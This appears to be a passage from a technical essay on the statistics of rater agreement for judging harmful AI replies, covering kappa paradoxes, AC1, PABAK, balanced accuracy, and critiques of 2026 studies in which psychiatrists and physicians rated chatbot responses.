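At 0.1 percent prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 replies contains one severe reply on average, and 37 percent of such samples contain none. To estimate a recall of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, researchers need about 140 severe replies. To find that many, they would have to label about 14,000 random replies at 1 percent prevalence and 140,000 at 0.1 percent. An enriched sample, which deliberately includes more severe replies, needs far fewer labels.

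### A perfect judge and a fallible rater

These calculations assume that the reference labels are correct. When severe harm is rare, even a careful rater's mistakes can ruin the measurement.

Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 replies are severe. One rater catches 90 of the 100 severe replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, which is 198 replies. The rater flags 288 replies, and more than two-thirds of them are not severe.

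A perfect judge flags exactly the 100 severe replies. It shares 90 of the rater's 288 flags, so its measured recall is 31 percent, and the researchers would conclude that it misses most severe harm. Its kappa is 0.46, although it agrees with the rater on 97.9 percent of replies. If half the replies had been severe, its measured recall against the same rater would have been 98 percent.

A majority vote repairs most of the damage if the raters' mistakes are independent, but not if they share them.

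| Reference label | Severe replies flagged | Other replies flagged | Perfect judge's measured recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0.46 |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 97 | 12 | 89% | 0.93 |
| Majority of three, all wrongly flagging the same 198 replies | 97 | 198 | 33% | 0.48 |

In the last row, the raters might all believe that any reply mentioning a drug dose is severely harmful. The perfect judge's measured recall could then never exceed 34 percent, however large the panel. The same would be true if all the raters shared a broader but defensible standard of severe harm.

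Measured recall can also fail to distinguish a perfect judge from a mediocre one. If the judge with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity makes mistakes that are independent of the single rater's, it flags 81 of the 90 severe replies that the rater caught and about 10 of the 198 that the rater flagged by mistake. Its measured recall is then 32 percent, slightly higher than the perfect judge's 31 percent. Precision does distinguish them in this case, at 16 percent for the mediocre judge and 90 percent for the perfect one.

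Rarity has the same effect on medical tests. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that as a disease becomes rarer, the error in measured recall grows and the error in measured specificity shrinks. Foody gives the example of a classifier with 80 percent recall and 80 percent specificity, scored against reference labels with 90 percent recall and 90 percent specificity. If their errors are independent, the classifier's measured recall is 68 percent at 30 percent prevalence and 50 percent at 10 percent prevalence.

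### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti identified two paradoxes of kappa in their 1990 paper, *High agreement but low kappa*. The better known is that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a kappa close to zero, because one label is much more common than the others.

The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they use a label. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 replies. If one flags 60 replies and the other flags 70, kappa is 0.13. If one flags 60 and the other flags 30, kappa is 0.26, even though they still agree on only 60 replies.

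*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) contains an example of the first paradox. A language model rewrote moral dilemmas from Reddit, and two reviewers checked 100 of the results. They agreed 98 percent of the time on whether the rewrite had changed the intended feature, but kappa was 0.00. One reviewer had said yes every time and the other 98 times, so chance agreement was also 98 percent. Whenever one rater gives the same answer every time, kappa is zero or undefined. On whether the central conflict had survived the rewriting, both reviewers said yes all 100 times. Chance agreement was therefore 100 percent, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula divides by zero.

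*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, also reports kappas of 0.000 where one annotator always chose the common label. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators scoring the form of a summary agreed exactly 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

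Judges have the same problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label how chatbots phrase refusals, and compared its labels with human ones on 77 refusals. On each of five features, the judge matched the human labels for 74 refusals, but kappa ranged from 0.552 to 0.917. Three mismatches produce a kappa of about 0.55 when only three or four refusals have the feature, and about 0.92 when half of them do. For hedging, the judge matched every human label, but kappa was undefined because neither the judge nor the humans found any. This perfect agreement is therefore no evidence that the judge can detect hedging.

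Researchers often treat a low kappa in such cases as a fault of the statistic, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute their pattern of results to the paradox. That explanation is fair for the reviewers who said yes 100 and 98 times, but poor for another row in the same table, where kappa was low because the reviewers did not agree on which rewrites contained unintended changes. Their overall agreement on that question was 75 percent, with a kappa of −0.04. One reviewer marked 19 rewrites and the other marked 8. For 75 percent agreement, they must have marked only one rewrite in common, when random marking would have produced one or two.

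A kappa near zero can thus mean that raters cannot recognise the rare category, or that the sample contains too few cases to tell. The counts in each cell usually show which explanation is right. If two raters each flag 10 replies out of 1,000, they agree on at least 98 percent of the replies even if they flag none of the same ones, so the informative figure is the number of replies both flagged.

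### Low kappas on MT-Bench

Kappa can also fall below agreement for a reason unrelated to rarity. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on three benchmarks. One of these, MT-Bench, contains 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its exact agreement with the experts. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

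Norman and colleagues explain the gap by the benchmark's balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement. But balance does the opposite. If the experts' labels are evenly split, chance agreement is exactly one-half with two labels and one-third with three, however the judge answers. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows what chance agreement the reported figures imply:

Pₑ = (Pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69.

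Balanced labels cannot produce this value. If chance agreement were one-third, as the paper assumes, an exact agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77.

Ties are a more likely cause. Norman and colleagues left out comparisons the experts called ties when they calculated exact agreement, but appear to have included them when they calculated kappa. Suppose 15 percent of the experts' labels were ties and the judge never called one. Its agreement over all the comparisons would be 72 percent, chance agreement would be 42.5 percent, and kappa would be 0.52, close to the reported value. On the untied comparisons alone, kappa would be about 0.70. Correcting for chance would then explain about 15 of the 34 points, and including the ties would explain the rest.

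The results on RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, also contradict the explanation that balanced labels widen the gap between agreement and kappa. RewardBench's original layout always puts the preferred answer first, so every correct label is "A" and every judge's kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers to balance the labels, and kappas rose to between 0.616 and 0.898. With balanced labels, RewardBench had the smallest average gap of the three benchmarks, about 10 points, largely because the judges made fewer errors there.

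Two other findings do not depend on how the researchers treated ties. First, judges' rankings changed greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the 5th-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are objectively correct. Second, a judge's consistency across repeated tests revealed little about its quality. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time (reliability 0.992), but it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions.

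### Prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1

Researchers who distrust kappa at low prevalence can use alternatives such as prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), Gwet's AC1 and Youden's *J*, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. The table compares four judges at 1 percent prevalence, again assuming the reference labels are correct.

| Judge | Agreement | Precision | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | *J* |
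|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: recall 90%, specificity 95% | 95.0% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Selective: recall 50%, specificity 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Flags 1% of replies at random | 98.0% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Always answers "safe" | 99.0% | undefined | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Because kappa subtracts chance agreement, it correctly gives zero to the random judge and the one that always answers "safe". But the selective judge, which misses half of all severe replies, scores much higher than the sensitive judge, which misses a tenth. Someone choosing a judge by kappa alone could accept five times as many missed severe replies to get fewer false alarms.

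PABAK sets chance agreement at one-half, as if each rater used both labels equally often. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports it alongside kappa and notes that it depends only on observed agreement. For yes-or-no labels, it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. PABAK removes the paradox but has the same weakness as percent agreement. The judge that always answers "safe" scores 0.98, higher than the sensitive judge's 0.90.

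AC1, which Gwet (2008) introduced in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* as a more stable alternative to kappa, rests on a more elaborate assumption. For yes-or-no labels, its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two raters flag. It assumes that raters agree by luck only on items where at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess matches half the time. The formula estimates how often raters guess from how evenly the labels are split, and a more lopsided split is taken as a sign of less guessing.

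*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) points out that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed one-half, while kappa's can approach 1, which causes the paradox. AC1 is therefore a reasonable choice for checking whether two raters will usually give an ordinary item the same label. If two doctors both find nothing wrong in 98 of 100 healthy patients, a kappa near zero would be a strange summary of their agreement.

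AC1 is less suitable for showing that raters can recognise a rare category, because raters can produce a lopsided split without being sure of their labels. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated raters who ignored the items and said yes at random 20 percent of the time. AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while a kappa-type measure was close to zero. If the raters said yes only 1 percent of the time, the same formulas would give an AC1 of 0.98 and a PABAK of 0.96.

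Menzner and Leidner don't regard this as a failure of AC1, because zero means something different for each measure. They recommend choosing the main measure before seeing the results and reporting at least one other. They also show that joint absences can matter. An engineer who leaves almost every box on an aircraft defect checklist unticked is doing useful work if they inspected the aircraft for each defect.

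However, categories that never occur can inflate AC1. In one of their examples, three annotators could assign any of 31 kinds of bias to four news sentences, but they never used 20 of those kinds. Removing the unused kinds lowered AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65, while the kappa-type measure stayed at 0.23. A long checklist of harms could make raters look more reliable in the same way if many of its categories go unused.

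Whether high agreement is good evidence depends on which label is in question. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, asked two annotators to compare 100 pairs of answers that differed only slightly in quality. The annotators agreed on 96 pairs, but both preferred the more specific answer in only one. The paper reports an AC1 of 0.958 and a PABAK of 0.920 instead of kappa, which the published figures imply is about 0.3. The high agreement was good evidence for the paper's point that people rarely see a clear difference between such answers, but it would have been poor evidence that the annotators could identify the exceptions.

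Because kappa and AC1 treat prevalence differently, they can move in opposite directions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four systems that searched company filings for limits on debt. When the researchers changed which documents counted, kappa rose slightly and AC1 fell slightly for all six pairs of systems. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 with kappa or applying kappa's verbal labels to AC1. An AC1 of 0.95 therefore shouldn't be called "almost perfect", as a kappa of 0.95 would be.

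Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting missed cases separately. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 for agreement but also counts the relevant studies that a model wrongly excluded. Two models can have similar F1 scores even though one misses many more relevant studies than the other.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's *J*

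Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers should stop choosing judges by agreement measures. If the correct labels are known, they say, researchers should measure how accurate the judge is, and correcting for chance is irrelevant. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. It ranks judges in the same order as *J*, because *J* is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1.

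Their main argument concerns a common use of judges, which is to find out which of two models produces more harmful replies. If a share *x* of a model's replies is harmful, the judge flags a share

*y* = recall × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

When the true share of severe replies, *x*, rises, the flagged share, *y*, rises by *J* times as much. Suppose one model gives severe replies 1 percent of the time and another 2 percent. The sensitive judge flags 5.85 percent of the first model's replies and 6.70 percent of the second's. The difference is 0.85 points, which is *J* times the true difference of 1 point. False alarms make both flagged shares far too high, so researchers have to correct them before using them as estimates of harm.

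Collot and colleagues tested the idea in 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked the models in 75.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 67.5 percent for plain accuracy and 61.7 percent for F1. But the simulated judges had recall and false-alarm rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so half of them were worse than chance. The models' true rates of harm ranged from 1 to 50 percent, so harm was far from rare in most of them. The simulation is good evidence against choosing a judge by plain accuracy or F1 under those conditions, but weaker evidence about how to choose between two decent judges when harm is rare.

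One of their real examples is closer to that choice. Two judges labelled 1,000 responses, of which 83 violated a rule.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues say that balanced accuracy correctly ranks Judge A above Judge B, while accuracy and F1 rank Judge B higher. Kappa would also rank Judge B higher, by 0.42 to 0.38. Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. If only 0.1 percent of cases were violations and both judges kept the same error rates, Judge A would raise about 360 more false alarms for each extra violation it caught. Both judges' balanced accuracy would be unchanged, so Judge A would still rank higher on that measure.

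This happens because *J* weights a percentage point of recall the same as a percentage point of specificity. At 1 percent prevalence, one missed severe reply counts as much as 99 false alarms, and at 0.1 percent, as much as 999. A crisis service might accept that trade-off, but a small team that has to read every flag might be unable to. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and they recommend also looking at the separate error rates.

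*J* can also favour the wrong judge for comparing models. It measures how much of the difference between models remains after the judge's errors, but does not account for the random noise that false alarms add. When two models have severe rates of 1 and 2 percent, the sensitive judge would need about 6,500 replies from each model for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The selective judge would need only about 2,700, although its *J* is 0.50 and the sensitive judge's is 0.85. The selective judge misses half the severe replies from both models, but it raises so few false alarms that the remaining difference is easier to detect.

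In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, 20 percent of responses are positive, and they prefer a judge with 25 percent recall and 97.5 percent specificity to one with 20 percent recall and no false alarms. The same calculation favors the second judge, because detecting a small difference between models near that prevalence would take about a quarter fewer responses with it.

Finally, Foody shows that errors in the reference labels make the measured value of *J* depend on prevalence. A perfect judge scored against the single rater who catches 90 percent of severe replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest has a measured *J* of 0.89 when half the replies are severe and 0.31 when 1 percent are. The sensitive judge's measured *J* at 1 percent prevalence is 0.26 if its errors are independent of the rater's. In a random sample of 1,000 replies at that prevalence, the rater would flag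 only about 29, too few to reliably tell the two judges apart by *J*.

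## Panel studies: doctors rating AI responses for harm and quality

The calculations so far used invented raters. Two studies from 2026 measured how much doctors disagree about real AI replies, and they at first seem to point to opposite causes. In one, three psychiatrists gave such different scores that the researchers concluded the psychiatrists held incompatible clinical outlooks. In the other, an analysis of more than 60,000 yes-or-no labels, the labels depended very little on which doctor gave them.

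### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts to test for ten kinds of dangerous reply, such as those that support suicidal thoughts, go along with delusions or encourage continued drug use. The prompts varied in how ill the imagined user was and how openly the user described the symptoms. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists, who had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience, did not know which model had written a reply. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a written description of each score. In a 90-minute training session beforehand, they had practised rating and discussed where their ratings differed.

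| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
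| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An ICC below 0.40 is commonly classed as poor, and the ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings is below that on every factor. Psychiatrists do not always agree with each other much better when they see patients in person. Jafari and colleagues note that the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, found kappas between 0.20 and 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

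Averaging three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC for all factors pooled to only 0.525. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists. Any one factor would probably take more, because pooling treats differences between factors, such as the generally lower scores for boundaries, as if they were differences between replies. The single-rater ICCs for the eight factors average only 0.21, and at that level reaching 0.80 would take about 15 psychiatrists. Severity of harm would take about 18 and boundaries about 42.

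Four factors have a negative alpha, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement worse than chance. Only the alpha for boundaries is clearly negative, because the confidence intervals for the other three include zero. Even that alpha could reflect a constant difference in strictness between the psychiatrists rather than opposite rankings of the replies. Suppose two raters give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2. They never contradict each other about which reply is better, yet alpha is −0.5 with squared distances, because all the variation in the scores is between raters. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people grade academic writing, links one of its own slightly negative alphas to the same kind of difference.

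The psychiatrists disagreed more on some topics than others. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by the average distance of the three scores from their mean, which is 0.44 if two psychiatrists give a 5 and the third gives a 4. It was 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. In the paper's table, disagreement was marginally higher, at 0.602, for replies that reinforce hallucinations, contrary to the abstract's claim that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most.

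The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but this evidence is weaker than it looks because ten topics make 45 possible pairs, and this pair compares the second-highest topic with the lowest. The measure also shrinks when scores cluster at one end of the scale. If nearly all the ADHD replies were plainly harmless, the psychiatrists had little room to differ, and the lower figure would not mean they were better at telling good ADHD replies from bad ones. An ICC for each topic would help separate these explanations.

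How much the psychiatrists disagreed also depended on which model wrote the reply. On empathy, they disagreed most about Grok-4's replies (0.684, against an average of 0.500 for the other models), and on boundaries, they disagreed most about GPT-5's (0.921). A reliability figure measured on one model's replies may therefore not apply to another's.

### Three clinical outlooks

The psychiatrists' scores partly match the priorities they described in their interviews. Psychiatrist A, who looked first for direct harm, gave the highest scores overall and generally passed a reply that avoided harm, even if it did little good. Psychiatrist B, who cared most about whether the user would keep seeking help, gave the most weight to empathy and practical next steps. Psychiatrist C, who stressed cultural context, was the strictest overall. C wanted the chatbot to state its limits, since it usually knows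 little about the user's circumstances.

This account fits the boundaries scores best. Psychiatrist C gave 92 percent of replies a 2 because they lacked an explicit reminder, while A was satisfied with a suggestion of professional help. Jafari and colleagues also report that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases, but this adds little because C's overall rate was already 92 percent.

Averaging such scores can produce a standard that nobody holds. Suppose A and B give a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2. The average is 3.3, but none of the three thinks the reply fits the instructions' description of level 3, which is a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still mildly over-directive. If two-thirds of psychiatrists would give a 4 and one-third a 2, the average would still be about 3.3 whether 11 of them rated the reply or 1,100. A judge could therefore match the average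 closely without applying any clinician's standard. The median would be 4, which adopts the more common standard and drops C's.

The scale's wording may have contributed to the dispute over boundaries, although the researchers argue that the dispute is about values and not wording. Level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral to professional care where warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer but stays within the chatbot's role and recommends a therapist meets half of each description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have removed much of the disagreement about what the reply contained, but A and C could still have disagreed about how much a missing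 disclaimer matters.

### Which end of the harm scale is safe

The paper is inconsistent about which direction its two harm scales run. In the written instructions, 5 is the safest score. For likelihood, 1 means harm is near-certain and 5 means the reply contains no harmful content or clearly discourages harmful action. But when Jafari and colleagues discuss the results, they treat higher scores as more harm. They conclude that C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the replies as both more dangerous and less helpful than the other two did, and they take this as a sign of a coherent outlook.

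The instructions fit the data much better. All three psychiatrists gave average scores close to 4 or above on both harm factors. If high scores meant harm, they would have rated a typical reply from these models as severely harmful and likely to be acted on, and also given it about 4 out of 5 for correctness.

If a score of 5 means safe, C was the most lenient of the three doctors on harm and the strictest on boundaries and empathy. B was the strictest on harm, and A, whose first question was whether a reply could hurt someone, was in between. On that reading, the doctors' outlooks from the interviews explain their boundaries scores well but their harm scores poorly, and harm is what a safety judge is usually meant to detect.

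The direction of the scale also affects the paper's conclusion that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk and did not tell severity and likelihood apart. Jafari and colleagues infer this from a correlation of 0.914 between the two ratings. However, a reply with nothing harmful in it gets a 5 on both scales, so if most replies were harmless, the ratings would correlate strongly even for raters who distinguished severity from likelihood perfectly.

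### What three raters can establish

Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so nobody can separate the outlook from the person. C's scores could reflect a view that a third of psychiatrists share or one that few do. The researchers also drew the three outlooks from interviews held after the ratings, which they analysed to explain the statistical patterns. People can usually give a coherent reason for a score afterwards, even if the score came from a habit of using a certain part of the scale.

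The confidence interval around the pooled ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, is narrow because many replies were scored, but it does not account for the uncertainty from having only three psychiatrists. With three raters, the usual 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of strictness across raters runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. Three other psychiatrists could have agreed much more or much less, and the figure of 11 raters is equally uncertain.

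Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is fair because it shows that three certified psychiatrists can disagree this much after training. They recommend that experts declare their outlook before rating. With several raters for each outlook, this would also test whether differing outlooks explain the disagreement. If they do, psychiatrists who share an outlook should agree more with one another than with the rest.

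### Skewed scores and strict raters

An ICC can be low because raters disagree or because the replies barely differ. Suppose raters' errors have a variance of 0.4. If the true quality of the replies has a variance of 0.6, the ICC is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60. If the replies are nearly all good and their true variance is only 0.1, the same raters with the same errors have an ICC of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* describes this effect in ratings of cognitive decline, where the ICCs fell for more severe impairment because the scores became more alike, although agreement between raters did not get worse.

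This effect could be large for the harm scores. C's average severity score was 4.73, and any score below 5 is at least a point lower, so at least 73 percent of C's severity scores must have been 5. For likelihood, the share is at least 78 percent. Adding some replies that everyone would call dangerous would raise the ICC without making the psychiatrists any more careful, and it would not show whether they can agree on the few doubtful replies in an ordinary sample. The number of replies that two or more psychiatrists placed in the lowest levels is the useful figure for that.

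Skew explains the boundaries scores less well. The ICC in the table counts consistent differences in strictness between raters as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise comparing it with a version that ignores such differences, because a gap between the two reveals a consistent bias. The three psychiatrists' average boundaries scores have a variance of 0.82, while the variance of individual scores around each psychiatrist's own average is about 0.5 for A and 0.2 for C. Removing the differences in strictness would raise the ICC from 0.087 to roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for any plausible spread in B's scores, which is in line with the other factors. Those differences would account for roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variance in boundaries scores.

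Neither explanation fully accounts for the ICC of only 0.295 for active listening. The three averages lie between 3.54 and 3.94, well below the top of the scale and fairly close together. The psychiatrists often disagreed about which replies showed better active listening.

Other panels have shown equally low agreement on subjects that leave doctors less room for differences in outlook. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons score 90 AI answers to patients' questions after back surgery. The ICC for a single surgeon's ratings was 0.250 for accuracy and 0.246 for patient safety. The surgeons gave the top accuracy score 76.7 percent of the time, so there was little variation between answers to detect. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study of answers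 to dental patients, reports an ICC of 0.486 for the average of three raters' accuracy scores, which implies about 0.24 for a single rater.

Averaging the surgeons' scores can also hide a warning. The same surgeon gave low safety scores to two answers, about showering and wound discharge. The other two surgeons scored those answers 3 or 4 out of 4, so the averages stayed at 3 or above. The averages don't show whether the first surgeon noticed a danger that the others missed or was just stricter.

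Reliability is much higher when the replies differ more and the question is narrower. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far chatbots recognised a user's growing delusions over 449 days of simulated use, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.82. Here too, one rater gave noticeably higher scores on average than the other three. The raters agreed most on four models that never got beyond the lowest stage. Alpha for those models was still near zero or negative, because their replies varied so little.

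In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers as correct or not and agreed with an average kappa of 0.61. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had an ICC of only 0.204 for a factor also called correctness, but they were scoring advice to a distressed person on five levels. Few of those replies were plainly wrong, whereas some models in the German study were right less than a fifth of the time.

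Doctors can agree reasonably well about harm too. For *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians scored the harm that 100 replies could do by leaving something out, and their weighted kappa was about 0.58. Seven of those replies were also scored in a more structured evaluation, where their average harm was 1.43, compared with the physicians' averages of 0.14 and 0.00. Seven replies are very few, but the physicians' scores on them were much closer to each other than to the structured evaluation's, and their agreement does not show that they were right.

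### 60,896 labels from 186 physicians

HealthBench is a medical test for language models that OpenAI released in 2025. To check its automated grader, OpenAI asked physicians to mark whether a model's reply met a given criterion. Each case combines a conversation, a reply and one of 34 criteria. In total, 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels for 29,511 cases, and exactly two physicians labeled nearly every case. They marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time and disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

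*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in the labels and the criterion for 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained. Excluding the labels of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The medical specialty of the question also explained little of the disagreement, as none of 300 comparisons between specialties was significant. A statistical model using the text of the conversation, reply and criterion predicted splits no better than chance.

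In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians split on 13.2 percent of cases where the prompt contained no uncertainty, and on 13.4 percent where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer. They split on 28.0 percent where the user had left out something relevant or phrased the question ambiguously, which makes the odds of a split 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

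Two physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can easily agree that a reply should say so. But when a user asks about a headache without giving an age or other symptoms, each physician has to imagine the patient, as one of the psychiatrists described doing. Missing facts can also let raters' outlooks affect their ratings. C wanted explicit disclaimers because the chatbot could not know the user's situation, so missing facts and differing outlooks overlap as explanations for disagreement.

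Borgohain and Mariathas treat the finding as a fairly clean causal test and suggest adding the missing information to prompts. But the finding is a correlation, and replies to prompts with missing information may also be judged on different criteria. Physicians disagreed in 30.0 percent of cases about whether a reply sought more context, compared with 19.2 percent of cases about whether it expressed uncertainty properly. Some of the extra disagreement could therefore come from the criteria rather than the missing information. The type of uncertainty also explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so adding all the missing information might leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

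### Strong rater effects in one study and almost none in the other

The unexplained 81.8 percent includes more than disagreement between physicians. The analysis has no term for the individual case, so when both physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another does not, that difference counts as unexplained. Two physicians disagree about 22 percent of the time, and with yes-or-no labels the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 61 percent of it, and at least 21 of the 81.8 percentage points come from differences between replies that physicians agreed about.

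The same figures give a kappa of about 0.38 between two physicians, or a reliability of roughly 0.3 within a single criterion. That is close to the figures for the psychiatrists' most reliable factors. Agreement was therefore similarly poor in the two studies, which differ mainly in how much of the disagreement can be traced to individual doctors.

Borgohain and Mariathas compare their 2.4 percent with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians on another medical benchmark, and suggest that yes-or-no labels may hide some of the structure. But the two numbers measure different things. The 0.43 is the share of variance that comes from the rated items, so a high value means good agreement. The 2.4 percent is the share that comes from some physicians being more lenient overall, and it can be low however much the physicians disagree.

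Differences in outlook could be common among physicians even if that share were zero. Suppose half of physicians fail only replies that overlook a possible suicide risk, and the other half fail only replies that are too cold to keep the user talking. If each fault occurs in a different 20 percent of replies, every physician passes 80 percent, so none is more lenient than another. Physicians with different outlooks disagree on 40 percent of replies, and two physicians drawn at random disagree on 20 percent on average, close to the HealthBench figure. All of that disagreement would count as unexplained.

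The psychiatrists' differences also cancel out, but less completely. On average, C scored boundaries 1.69 points lower than A but the two harm factors more than 0.4 points higher, so C's overall average is only 0.55 points lower. An analysis that used a single leniency figure for each psychiatrist would miss most of their disagreement on boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician's strictness to vary by criterion, that variation accounted for over half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion, or about 8 percent of the total variance. This is still small, but it is several times the effect of overall leniency.

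The label format probably also affects how much raters disagree. On a five-point scale, raters can differ on every reply just by preferring different parts of the scale. A yes-or-no question about a specific criterion gives them less freedom, and several physicians had already agreed that OpenAI's criteria were important. The number of raters per case affects how well a disagreement can be explained. All three psychiatrists scored every reply, so their habits are easy to see. With only two physicians per case, a disagreement doesn't show which view is more common or whether the same physicians regularly take the same side.

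Physicians' inconsistency in their own judgments could also explain a large part of the HealthBench disagreement, but no physician labelled the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If physicians are nearly as inconsistent when rating chatbot replies, some of the apparent differences between them would disappear with repeated labels.

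The highest agreement a judge could reach with one physician's labels on HealthBench depends on why physicians disagree. It would be about 87 percent if all the disagreement came from random slips, but only 78 percent if physicians split evenly on 44 percent of cases and agreed on the rest.

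## Panel studies: rating empathy and therapeutic alliance

In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists gave each reply a single score for empathy and validation, and agreed poorly. Other researchers split empathy into parts and ask about each one separately. EPITOME, a widely used scheme, has three parts. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Explorations try to find out more about the person's feelings and experiences. Interpretations communicate an understanding of those feelings and experiences. The chatbot in the invented case of the worn-out user shows warmth but does not explore, because it never asks what the user means by wanting everything to stop.

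Therapeutic alliance is a property of a relationship rather than of a single reply. It has three components: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement that the tasks will help, and a personal bond between client and therapist. The usual measure is a questionnaire called the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short version has 12 statements, four for each component, which the rater scores from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). Clients, therapists and outside observers each have their own version.

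### Visible acts and inferred states

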